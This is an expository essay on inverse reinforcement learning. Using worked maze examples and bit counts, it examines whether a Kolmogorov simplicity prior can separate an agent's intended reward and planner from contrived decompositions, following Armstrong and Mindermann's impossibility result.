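# Can a simplicity prior tell an agent's real reward from a contrived one? Counting the bits

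## The problem: one behaviour, many possible goals

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. This is difficult because behaviour depends on both the agent's goal and how the agent turns that goal into action, mistakes included. Neither can be observed directly, and very different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest combination does not solve this problem.

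*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who is looking for a place to eat. She walks along the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe, but turns left on the way and eats at a Donut Store. She may have wanted a donut all along, but then she chose a poor route, because another branch of the same store was closer to where she started. Or she may have wanted the cafe and gone to the wrong place. Her walk is suboptimal either way, so we can't identify her goal without also assuming something about her mistakes.

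### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent's goal and its mistakes as separate mathematical objects. They start with the agent's behaviour, described by a policy, written π, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including situations that never occur. If an agent can move north, south, east or west in a maze of 100 by 100 cells, its policy is a table with 10,000 entries, one move per cell. Most of those cells may be far from the path the agent takes.

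A reward function, written R, assigns a number to each state and action (here, each cell and move) and represents what the agent wants. An agent that wants to get out of the maze quickly might have a reward of 1 for the move into the exit and −0.01 for every other move, so delay lowers its total reward. The planner, written p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Given the exit reward, a perfectly rational planner returns the policy of taking the shortest route from every cell, while the planner of an agent with a poor sense of direction returns a policy with some wrong turns.

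A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy π when p(R) = π, and the pair (p, R) is then a decomposition of π. The observer wants to find the intended decomposition, the pair that people would accept as a fair account of what the agent wants and where it errs.

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment. In the maze, that means all 10,000 entries. This observer can already predict every move and would learn nothing from watching further, so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a lack of data.

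### Why assuming rationality fails

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building a capable artificial agent. They also remarked that a reward function often describes behaviour far more concisely than the policy does. In the maze, one line about the exit can replace 10,000 table entries, and much of the later hope for simplicity is based on cases like that.

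The usual way to make the problem tractable is to fix the planner in advance. The simplest choice is perfect rationality, under which Alice's route makes sense only if she likes the route itself. The standard relaxation is noisy rationality, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(α·EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliable the agent is. At α = 0 the agent acts at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect choice. Errors that lose more expected utility are rarer, and over many observations the errors average out.

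Human errors often don't average out, because they go in the same direction every time. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-rational model may predict this person's behaviour very well and still infer the wrong values.

Alice's problem may be of the same kind. An agent with hyperbolic discounting divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply it discounts. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 now and the second $3.23. On this account, Alice prefers the cafe while both places are far off, fails to foresee how much she will want the donut from a few steps away, and gives in when she gets there.

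Evans and colleagues built a program that considers such explanations, and gave it data on three trips in which an agent went to the donut chain twice and the cafe once. The program assigned a probability of only 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. But a version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

More observations do not correct a wrong model of the planner. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the demonstrator may be slightly mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes, and the resulting error persists however many demonstrations the learner gets. The method also gives no warning of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the inferred reward is still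 well defined under a wrong model of decision-making, though it need not be the agent's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains that the learned reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out part of their situation. For example, if a driver avoided a bridge because they wrongly believed it was closed, the model would infer that they dislike bridges.

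Evans and colleagues could infer something about Alice's goals because they chose beforehand which mistakes the program would consider, namely false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise. Researchers are still studying whether behaviour alone could reveal the right list. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether a user's bias is identifiable from behaviour at all.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

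Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who makes no assumption about the planner. Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. (The theorem has a companion half. For any planner that can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so.)

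In Alice's case, this planner is the hypothesis that she would have walked to the Donut Store no matter what she wanted. It is equally consistent with her loving donuts and with her hating them. The hypothesis is absurd as psychology, but her behaviour provides no evidence against it.

A junction with two turnings shows how little the observation does by itself. Suppose the agent wants to go either left or right, and it turns left. Four planners are possible: one picks the side the agent wants, one picks the other side, one always goes left and one always goes right. If the agent wants left, two of the four produce a left turn. If it wants right, two of the four do so as well. An observer who gives the planners equal weight, and who began at even odds between the two goals, is still at even odds after seeing the turn. In symbols, the probability of the behaviour given the reward is

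P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the result as an instance of David Hume's old point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

Perhaps an observer who cannot identify the goal could at least act safely. Suppose a helper has to act for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. The regret of the helper's policy, Reg(π, R), is the reward that the best policy for R would have collected minus the reward that π collects. Here π is the helper's policy, not the person's. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this quantity from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways. For any policy π,

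max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose in the worst case. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour cannot rule that reward function out.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and over ten steps the best policy for R collects 10 and the worst collects 0. The reversed function gives 1 − R at every step, so a policy that collects 8 under R collects 2 under the reverse. Its regret is 2 under R and 8 under the reverse. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a household robot whose reward readings go to the maximum when it stands in the shower. Those readings may be faulty, so the robot could bake cakes instead.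 But the cake readings may be the faulty ones and the shower readings correct, and the robot cannot tell without further information.

This is a worst-case bound, so it assigns no probability to the bad reward function. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, given that they allowed every possible corruption of the signal. A helper with good reason to think the reversed goal unlikely could disregard most of the threat, but the helper has no basis for taking some hypotheses more seriously than others.

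### Why simplicity looked like the remedy

Elsewhere in learning theory, simplicity provides that ground. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states a no-free-lunch theorem for classification: if every way of labelling a set of objects is equally likely, no algorithm beats random guessing on the objects it hasn't seen. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence against a green sky tomorrow. With two labels, an algorithm is wrong about unseen objects half the time, however many examples it has studied.

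Lattimore and Hutter blame the assumption of equal likelihood. A lookup table can fit any past data by listing them, but such tables predict badly, and scientists prefer a short rule that fits equally well. Once the prior favours short rules, some algorithm beats guessing. They call the proposition that establishes this extremely weak, but they also give an algorithm that does well on structured problems if its training examples are good. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) adds empirical evidence. The labels of real datasets compress a great deal, which uniformly random labels almost never do, and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training.

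A simplicity prior helps with some problems more than others. In optimisation, where the task is to find the highest value of an unknown function, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that it helps only a little. The expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of options, because some functions are flat except for a single peak, which makes them very short to describe but very hard to search. This result was an earlier example of simplicity failing to pick out the property that someone cared about.

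Still, Armstrong says in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he at first thought the analogy with prediction might work. The planner that sends Alice to the Donut Store regardless of her wishes looks like a lookup table, so one would expect it to be long, while "She wants the cafe but gives in to temptation" seems short.

In ordinary prediction, a lookup table and a law of nature make different predictions about tomorrow, so tomorrow's data can help to separate them. But compatible pairs predict the same action in every situation, so no data will ever separate them, and only the prior can favour one over another.

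### Measuring simplicity in bits

Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity to make "short" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x and then halts. Regular objects have low complexity. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) show that a string of n zeros has complexity of at most about log n + 2 log log n bits (with logarithms to base 2) plus a fixed overhead. For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits plus the overhead. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. In the maze, any policy fits in roughly 20,000 bits, two for each cell, and the policy "always go north" needs only a tiny fraction of that. No algorithm can compute K in general. Finding a program that outputs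 x proves that K(x) is at most that program's length, but a shorter program may exist.

The simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2^(−K). One way to motivate this weight is that if each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a particular K-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−K). Each additional bit halves the weight, so an explanation 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. Grünwald and Vitányi call this distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". For the weights to behave like probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, ensures this by requiring that no valid program is the beginning of another.

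Statements about K usually hold only "up to a constant", written O(1), partly because K depends on the choice of programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi use LISP and Java as their example. Adding a Java-to-LISP compiler turns a Java program for x into a LISP program for x. If the compiler adds 5,000 bits (an illustrative figure), then the LISP complexity of x exceeds its Java complexity by at most 5,000 bits, for every x. That difference is negligible if x is a whole library, but it could be decisive when comparing two explanations that differ by a few hundred bits, so the choice of language needs to be checked separately.

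The last tool is the chain rule, which gives the cost of describing two things together:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

Here x* is the shortest program for x (the first in order, if there are several), and K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x* as input. Let x be a record of 1,000 coin tosses with no pattern in it. If y is the same record backwards, a short reversing program gets y from x*, so the shortest program for both records is little more than 1,000 bits long. If y instead records 1,000 fresh tosses, having x* doesn't shorten the program for y, and the pair takes about 2,000 bits.

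The rule needs the asterisk because x* provides both x, which is its output when run, and K(x), which is its length. K(x) cannot in general be computed from x alone, so replacing x* with x can make the equation off by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the lengths involved.

Now let the policy take the place of x, and a compatible pair (p, R) the place of y. A short fixed program can run p on R and so recover π, which means that listing π next to the pair adds only a constant. The chain rule becomes

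K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

Up to a constant, then, the bit count for every compatible pair includes all the bits needed for the policy. Only the second term, the excess, varies from pair to pair. It is the number of bits needed to specify the decomposition once the shortest program for the policy is known. For simplicity to favour Alice's weakness for donuts over the planner that sends her to the Donut Store whatever she wants, the weakness must have the smaller excess.

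## Writing out the contrived explanations and counting their bits

The planner that sends Alice to the Donut Store regardless of what she wants seems to be as long as a lookup table. We can check this by writing such explanations out as programs. Armstrong and Mindermann do this for three decompositions they call degenerate. They build each one mechanically from the policy, and none contains a judgement about what the agent wants.

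### Three pairs that fit any policy

The first pair uses the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns π for every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the indifferent planner and write it p_π. Since any reward function will do, they pick the shortest one, which gives 0 to every state and action. The pair is (p_π, 0).

In the second pair, the information about the policy moves into the reward function. R_π gives 1 to the action that π takes in a state and 0 to every other action:

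R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The planner can then be very simple, such as the greedy planner, p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Suppose the agent's policy is to go east in some cell of the maze. R_π gives 1 to going east from that cell and 0 to going north, south or west, so the greedy planner goes east. The same thing happens in the other 9,999 cells, so p_g(R_π) = π.

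Reversing both signs in the second pair gives the third. For any planner p, the negative planner −p does what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the same cell, −R_π gives −1 to going east and 0 to the other moves, so the anti-greedy agent goes east too. In symbols, −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

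These pairs imply very different advice for a helper, and none of it depends on the exit. If the agent's reward is 0 everywhere, nothing the helper does can matter to it. If the reward is R_π, the agent is already doing everything right, and the helper should let it carry on, even when it takes wrong turns. If the reward is −R_π, the agent is making the worst possible choice at every step, and the helper should get it to do anything else.

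A reward like R_π also works for planners that look further ahead than the greedy one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, every policy is optimal in the long run for some reward function. The reward function it uses is almost R_π, except that it gives a reward of −1 for actions the policy never takes instead of rewarding the ones it does. If the policy always takes the same action in each state, it is the only optimal policy for that reward.

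The switch from rewards to penalties matters in the maze if the trip ends at the exit. R_π gives 1 for each correct step, so a far-sighted agent next to the exit would earn more by repeatedly stepping away and back, getting 1 on every second step, than by leaving and earning nothing more. With penalties, the agent loses nothing by following the policy and at least 1 by departing from it, so the far-sighted agent leaves. The greedy planner never has this problem because it considers only the next move.

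A reward for doing whatever the agent does can even be a sensible interpretation of its behavior. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outside observer presses a third button, marked X. The agent may like the first button, in which case pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. It may like the second, in which case pressing X releases it from an annoying obligation. Or pressing X may change which button it enjoys, so that it is always doing what it likes. This last reading is R_π. Armstrong gives the agent's entire algorithm, which is a few lines long, but it doesn't show which reading is right.

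### Proposition 7

To compare lengths, Armstrong and Mindermann break the constructions down into six basic operations:

- f₁ adds the zero reward to a planner: f₁(p) = (p, 0).
- f₂ adds the greedy planner to a reward function: f₂(R) = (p_g, R).
- f₃ runs a planner on a reward function: f₃(p, R) = p(R).
- f₄ reverses both signs: f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R).
- f₅ turns a policy into its indifferent planner: f₅(π) = p_π.
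- f₆ turns a policy into the reward for following it: f₆(π) = R_π.

Planners, policies and reward functions are all functions, so we measure the programs that compute them. Each operation takes such programs and adds a little code. For the greedy planner, the code is a loop over the possible actions that stores the best one so far. For f₆, it is a few lines that take a state and an action, run the program for π on the state, and return 1 if the result matches the action and 0 otherwise. These lines are the same however long the program for π is.

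Chaining the operations gives a route from any compatible pair to each degenerate one. To get (p_π, 0), run the pair to obtain the policy, turn the policy into an indifferent planner and add the zero reward. In symbols, reading from right to left:

F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃.

Likewise, F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ leads to (p_g, R_π), and F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ leads to (−p_g, −R_π). Armstrong and Mindermann also need F₄, which is another name for f₄, for the intended pair with both signs reversed.

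The F-complexity of a programming language is the largest number of bits that any of these four routes can add to any pair:

max over (p, R) and Fᵢ of K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R).

This number can't be negative because applying F₄ twice restores the original pair. If F₄ makes one pair shorter, it must make another longer. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language simply "reasonable" when c is intuitively low enough, but they don't propose a threshold.

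Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with π. For the proof, let (p, R) be that shortest pair. Because p(R) = π, applying F₁ to it produces (p_π, 0). The language is c-reasonable, so this step adds at most c bits:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two pairs.

The proof is this short because the definition of a c-reasonable language already assumes most of what the proof needs. Ordinary languages seem likely to have a small c for these six operations, since a programmer would write each in a line or two, though one could dispute this.

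Proposition 7 doesn't identify the shortest compatible pair, though. The intended pair could be the shortest, with the degenerate pairs at most c bits longer, and the proposition would still hold. So the proposition alone doesn't show that simplicity favours the wrong answer. The intended pair would also have to be longer than the degenerate ones, which is a separate claim with its own argument.

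### A floor and a ceiling

The same result is easier to see by measuring everything against the policy. The floor follows from the chain rule, by which every compatible pair includes the bits for the policy:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − O(1).

In the other direction, a short fixed piece of code, the wrapper, turns a program for π into a program for a degenerate pair. So for each of the three,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + O(1).

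The first constant is the length of the instruction to run the planner on the reward function, and the second is the length of the wrapper. Neither depends on the agent. Likewise, in Armstrong's earlier version of the theorem, the degenerate pairs are either simpler than the intended pair or longer by a constant that does not depend on the intended pair. If the policy takes ten million bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes ten million and a few dozen, and the extra bits are at most the length of the wrapper.

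This is also where the comparison with a lookup table fails. The indifferent planner has to contain the whole policy, but it can store it as the shortest program for π, which is as long as a table only if the policy has no regularity to exploit. Any regularity that lets the agent's behaviour be compressed also lets the contrived explanation be compressed.

These three pairs are not the only ones near the floor. The greedy planner would also return π for a reward function that gives 2 for the correct moves in the northern half of the maze and 1 for those in the southern half, and this pair would take a few more bits to describe. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested rejecting bad candidates by checking them against obvious cases, such as a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Armstrong answered that rejecting any particular reward function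 is easy and takes at most one bit, but that a great many others remain.

### The prices in the maze

Suppose the agent in the 100-by-100 maze always follows the shortest route to the exit, with a fixed rule for choosing between routes of equal length. The bit counts below are assumed for illustration, not measured from real programs, and a different programming language would change them.

The observer knows the map, so no program has to include it. A grid of this size has 19,800 places where an inner wall could stand. If the observer didn't know the map and the walls followed no pattern, a program that searched for routes would need up to 19,800 bits to describe them.

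A lookup table of the policy takes 20,000 bits, as before. A planner that searches for the shortest path takes 400 bits. The goal takes 14 bits, because 13 bits can distinguish only 8,192 cells and 14 can distinguish 16,384. The intended pair therefore takes 414 bits. The instruction to run the planner on the goal adds 5 bits, which brings the policy to 419.

| Description | How it is made up | Bits |
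| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 10,000 cells at 2 bits each | 20,000 |
| Intended pair | path search (400) and exit cell (14) | 414 |
| Policy π | intended pair and an instruction to run it (5) | 419 |
| (p_π, 0) | policy and wrapper (10) | 429 |
| (p_g, R_π) | policy and wrapper (55) | 474 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | the 474-bit pair and two minus signs (8) | 482 |

The 10-bit wrapper contains a constant 0 and an instruction to ignore the input. The 55-bit wrapper has to contain the greedy planner's loop over the four moves and the code that compares a proposed move with the policy's move.

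To compute the reward for going east from some cell, the 474-bit program searches for the shortest path from that cell to the exit and returns 1 if the path starts by going east. So the program for the contrived goal contains the intended planner and the intended goal, and runs them every time it computes a reward. It is 474 bits long instead of 20,055 because it reuses the 414 bits of the intended explanation. Somebody who read the code could find the exit cell there, but in the pair, the exit is only a detail in the calculation of R_π. A helper that took R_π as the agent's goal would have no reason to care about the exit itself.

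The size of the wrappers depends little on the agent. In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the table grows to 2 million bits, but the exit cell needs only 20 bits instead of 14. The intended pair then takes 420 bits and the contrived pairs take 435, 480 and 488, so all four grow by 6 bits. Suppose instead that somebody filled in the original table by tossing coins, so that the policy has no pattern. The policy then takes about 20,000 bits and the contrived pairs about 20,010, 20,055 and 20,063. The contrived explanations are much longer than before only because the policy takes more bits to describe.

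In the table, (−p_g, −R_π) is 68 bits longer than the intended pair, so a language with these bit counts can't be c-reasonable for any c below 68. The intended pair is the shortest of the four decompositions here, 15 bits shorter than (p_π, 0), and Proposition 7 allows this. But the maze agent is an easy case, because it makes no mistakes that the intended pair would have to describe.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by directly giving its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given the system's behaviour, and illustrates the method with an object moving through a toy grid world. In this report's maze example, describing the agent by its goal takes 414 bits and listing its moves takes 20,000, so an observer who prefers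 short descriptions will soon conclude that a path search is involved. But the contrived pairs involve the same search, so this comparison gives no evidence against them.

### Rewarding the policy or rewarding the record

People often confuse R_π with another contrived goal, that of producing exactly the history the observer recorded. This goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses it to argue that any observed behaviour is consistent with an agent being coherent, meaning roughly that it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The agent could have a utility function that ranks the observed history above all others. AI Impacts refers to Rohin Shah, whose 2018 discussion made this kind of construction well known in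 AI safety.

A construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) covers both goals. Its reward function gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if the agent's history so far belongs to some set H. Leike and colleagues let H be the histories in which an artificial agent behaves as its user intends, to show that if such behaviour is possible, some reward function produces it. They call the example trivial and add that in practice a learned reward model may lack the capacity to represent this function, or may need too much data to learn it.

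If the reward function rewards the policy, H contains every history that π could produce from any starting cell, whereas if it rewards the record, H contains only the history the observer saw and its earlier stages. Both reward functions give the agent full reward for everything it has done so far, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. But describing the first set requires a program for the policy, while describing the second requires the record itself.

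In the maze, if the starting cell is known and the program for the record lists the moves one by one, each step takes 2 bits and a wrapper like the one around R_π adds 55. The reward for the record therefore takes 2n + 55 bits after n steps. After 10 steps that is 75 bits, far less than any of the decompositions in the table. The total passes the intended pair's 414 bits at step 180 and the 474 bits of (p_g, R_π) at step 210. After 1,000 steps, it is 2,055 bits.

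This agent is predictable, so a long record has a shorter description than a list of its moves. A program can compute the moves from the policy and store only the number of steps, which takes about 10 bits for anything up to 1,000. The description length then levels off at around 484 bits, 10 more than for (p_g, R_π). This program is in effect the policy reward with an added instruction to stop giving reward after a certain step.

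Noise removes that shortcut. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a coin toss decides at each step whether the agent moves or stays put. The recorded history now includes the results of all the tosses, which no program can compress much below 1 bit each. After 1,000 steps, the reward for the record takes about 1,000 more bits to write than it did on a dry floor. The policy reward still takes 474 bits, because it rewards the right move from whichever cell the agent is in, regardless of how the agent got there.

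The two rewards also lead to different predictions. Under the contrived reward, all actions earn the same amount once the record ends, or if someone puts the agent in a cell it has never visited. The agent then has no reason to prefer one move to another. Strictly speaking, a greedy planner with this reward is therefore a decomposition of π only if its tie-breaking rule agrees with π everywhere off the recorded path.

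If the planner breaks ties at random, it gives the agent's actual next move a probability of 1/4, or 2^(−2), which is a loss of 2 bits. The observer could avoid the loss by rewriting the reward to include the new move, but the extra entry also adds 2 bits. So as long as the reward for the record lists only past moves, its total grows by 2 bits with every step, while (p_g, R_π) predicts each move with certainty and stays at 474 bits.

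The reward for the record therefore behaves like the lookup tables that Lattimore and Hutter discuss, and a preference for short descriptions eventually rules it out. The hope that made-up goals have long descriptions holds for this reward. R_π is just as made up, but it is a rule that covers every cell, and it predicts the agent's next move as well as the intended explanation does.

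## Counting the bits of the intended explanation

A simplicity prior can distinguish the intended pair from the degenerate ones only by length, and Proposition 7 does not establish how long the intended pair is.

### The excess

By the chain rule, the length of a compatible pair is the length of the policy plus the excess:

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

*The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) states the chain rule for finite strings of bits. The maze meets this condition if we write rewards with a fixed number of decimal places. This makes the number of reward functions finite, so even a planner is a finite table, though an enormous one.

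When we use this identity to compare two compatible pairs, K(π) cancels, so the difference in their lengths equals the difference in their excesses, up to a constant. The comparison therefore doesn't require K(π) for a human being, which nobody knows, and the whole dispute is about the size of the excess.

The excess counts bits and ignores running time. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) explains that x* contains the same information as x together with the number K(x). Given both, a program can find x* by running all programs of length K(x) in parallel and keeping the first one that outputs x. So π* contains hardly more information than π. For a policy of ten million bits, the number K(π) takes 24 bits to write down, plus a few to mark where it ends. But having π* saves a search that no real computer could finish.

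We can also think of the excess as the information needed to choose one pair among several. If n pairs of about the same length all produce the policy, that choice takes about log₂ n bits. Armstrong gives a small example in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. Somebody bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. They value the kind they prefer at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale the announcer says either 60 or 0, at random, which raises or lowers the bid by €10. A person who prefers milk chocolate therefore bids €50 for it after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0.

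Psychologists call this anchoring and treat it as a bias. But the bidder might enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and value that pleasure at €10. Another possibility is that the bidder prefers dark chocolate. The announcer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". If "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" takes €10 off, a bidder who prefers dark chocolate bids exactly like one who prefers milk chocolate. Armstrong lists six combinations of tastes and biases that produce the same bids in every case. Choosing one of them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, if their descriptions are equally long.

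### The maze and the empty grid

In the maze, the intended pair takes 414 bits and the policy takes 419. The extra 5 bits are the instruction to run the planner on the goal. The difference is therefore −5. A conditional complexity can't be negative, but −5 is zero up to a constant. The difference is near zero because the shortest program for the policy already contains the path search and the exit cell as separate parts, so removing its last instruction leaves the intended pair.

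If we remove all the inner walls, the agent can follow a shortest path without searching, by comparing its own row and column with those of the exit and taking a step that reduces the difference. If the code for this takes 60 bits and the exit cell takes 14, the policy takes 74 bits. The 10-bit wrapper turns it into (p_π, 0), which takes 84 bits. The bit counts in this example, like those in the maze, are assumed for illustration.

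Suppose also that this is the same agent as before, and that people who know it would describe it as a route-finder that can get round walls. Then the intended planner is still the 400-bit path search, and the intended pair still takes 414 bits.

| | Maze | Empty grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy π | 419 | 74 |
| (p_π, 0) | 429 | 84 |
| Intended pair | 414 | 414 |
| Excess of the intended pair | −5 | 340 |
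| Intended pair minus (p_π, 0) | −15 | 330 |

In the empty grid, where the agent makes no mistakes, the intended pair loses by 330 bits. These bits describe what the planner would do with other reward functions, such as one that penalised the agent for crossing the middle of the grid. The policy shows what the planner does with only one reward function, so most of the planner's abilities don't affect it.

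A cruder pair does better. Its planner finds the cell with the highest reward and steps straight towards it, and its reward function is the right one. It takes a few bits more than the policy's 74, so it is about as long as (p_π, 0), and a small change in the programming language could make either of them the shorter. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an observer doesn't need the right planner as long as the reward is right. In the empty grid, a simplicity prior might favour the right reward, but only by a few bits, and the observer would still be wrong about how the agent behaves when it wants something more complicated.

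### The bits in a bias

Armstrong's main argument concerns the mistakes that humans make and the maze agent does not. He argued in 2017 that the intended pair determines not only the policy but also a bias for every action, meaning how far the action falls short of the best one according to R. These biases cover every human bias and every instance of limited rationality, which is a lot of information. The indifferent planner with its zero reward has no biases, and neither does a fully rational planner. Armstrong therefore expected the intended pair to be longer.

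To see what this argument needs, write B for the table of biases. A program can compute B from the pair, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that processing by a computable function cannot create algorithmic information. So the pair is at least as complex as the policy and B together, up to a constant. Applying the chain rule to π and B gives

K(p, R | π*) ≥ K(B | π*) − O(1).

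So B must remain complicated even for somebody who already has the shortest program for the policy. If a short program could compute the biases from π*, the biases would add almost nothing to the excess, however many there were.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper, turned the argument into a theorem. They used a simpler measure of bias that looks only at the immediate reward:

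B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a).

For (p_π, 0) this is 0 in every state, because all rewards are 0. For (p_g, R_π) it is also 0, because the agent always takes the action with the highest reward. For (−p_g, −R_π) it is −1 everywhere. All three tables are trivial to describe. The intended pair should produce a more irregular table, because people make mistakes and because even a perfect planner sometimes gives up an immediate reward for a later one. (In the maze this measure would miss most wrong turns. A right turn and a wrong turn both earn −0.01 at the time, and the cost of the wrong one comes later.)

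The theorem uses a constant C large enough to cover each small piece of code in the constructions, so the degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the policy π. It assumes that π and B together take over 5C more bits to describe than π alone. Getting π and B from the intended pair takes at most C bits, so the intended pair is more than 4C bits longer than π, and therefore longer than the degenerate pairs.

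The proof is correct, but its second assumption is almost the same as its conclusion. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the final paper appeared, called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, and thought Armstrong and Mindermann had picked the number 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and found their explanation convincing after reading their response. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that a simple way to get from the policy to the biases would undermine the theorem.

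### Two hundred odd moves

We can count these bits in the maze by giving the agent some faults. Suppose that in 200 of the 10,000 cells it makes a move that isn't on its shortest path, and that the cells and moves follow no pattern. Specifying the cells takes about 1,409 bits, because there are "10,000 choose 200" ways to pick them. Specifying which of three other moves the agent makes takes log₂ 3 bits per cell, or about 317 bits for all 200. The total is about 1,726 bits.

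Every compatible pair needs those 1,726 bits, because it has to reproduce the policy. The policy now takes 2,145 bits and (p_π, 0) takes 2,155. So far the odd moves make no difference to the comparison.

But people who know the agent would not call all the odd moves mistakes. Suppose they would call 100 of them mistakes, which belong in the planner, and the other 100 tastes, which belong in the reward function because the agent likes that move in that cell. (We assume the planner acts on a taste only in the cell itself, so the taste doesn't change the route elsewhere.) There are "200 choose 100" ways to pick which 100 of the 200 moves are mistakes, so specifying one takes about 196 bits. The policy is the same whichever 100 we pick.

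| | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Policy π | 2,145 |
| (p_π, 0) | 2,155 |
| (p_g, R_π) | 2,200 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | 2,208 |
| Intended pair, sorted by a 20-bit rule | 2,160 |
| Intended pair, sorted case by case | 2,336 |

Sorted case by case, the intended pair is 181 bits longer than (p_π, 0), although it was 15 bits shorter before the agent had any faults. This is a small example of Armstrong's argument, and it also shows that his theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. If C were 50 bits, the theorem would require the biases to add more than 250 bits. Here they add only 196, but the intended pair is still the longest in the table.

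Most of the difference disappears if a short rule can sort the odd moves into mistakes and tastes. Suppose the odd moves in dead ends are mistakes, all the others are tastes, and this rule takes 20 bits to write. The intended pair then takes 2,160 bits, only 5 more than (p_π, 0).

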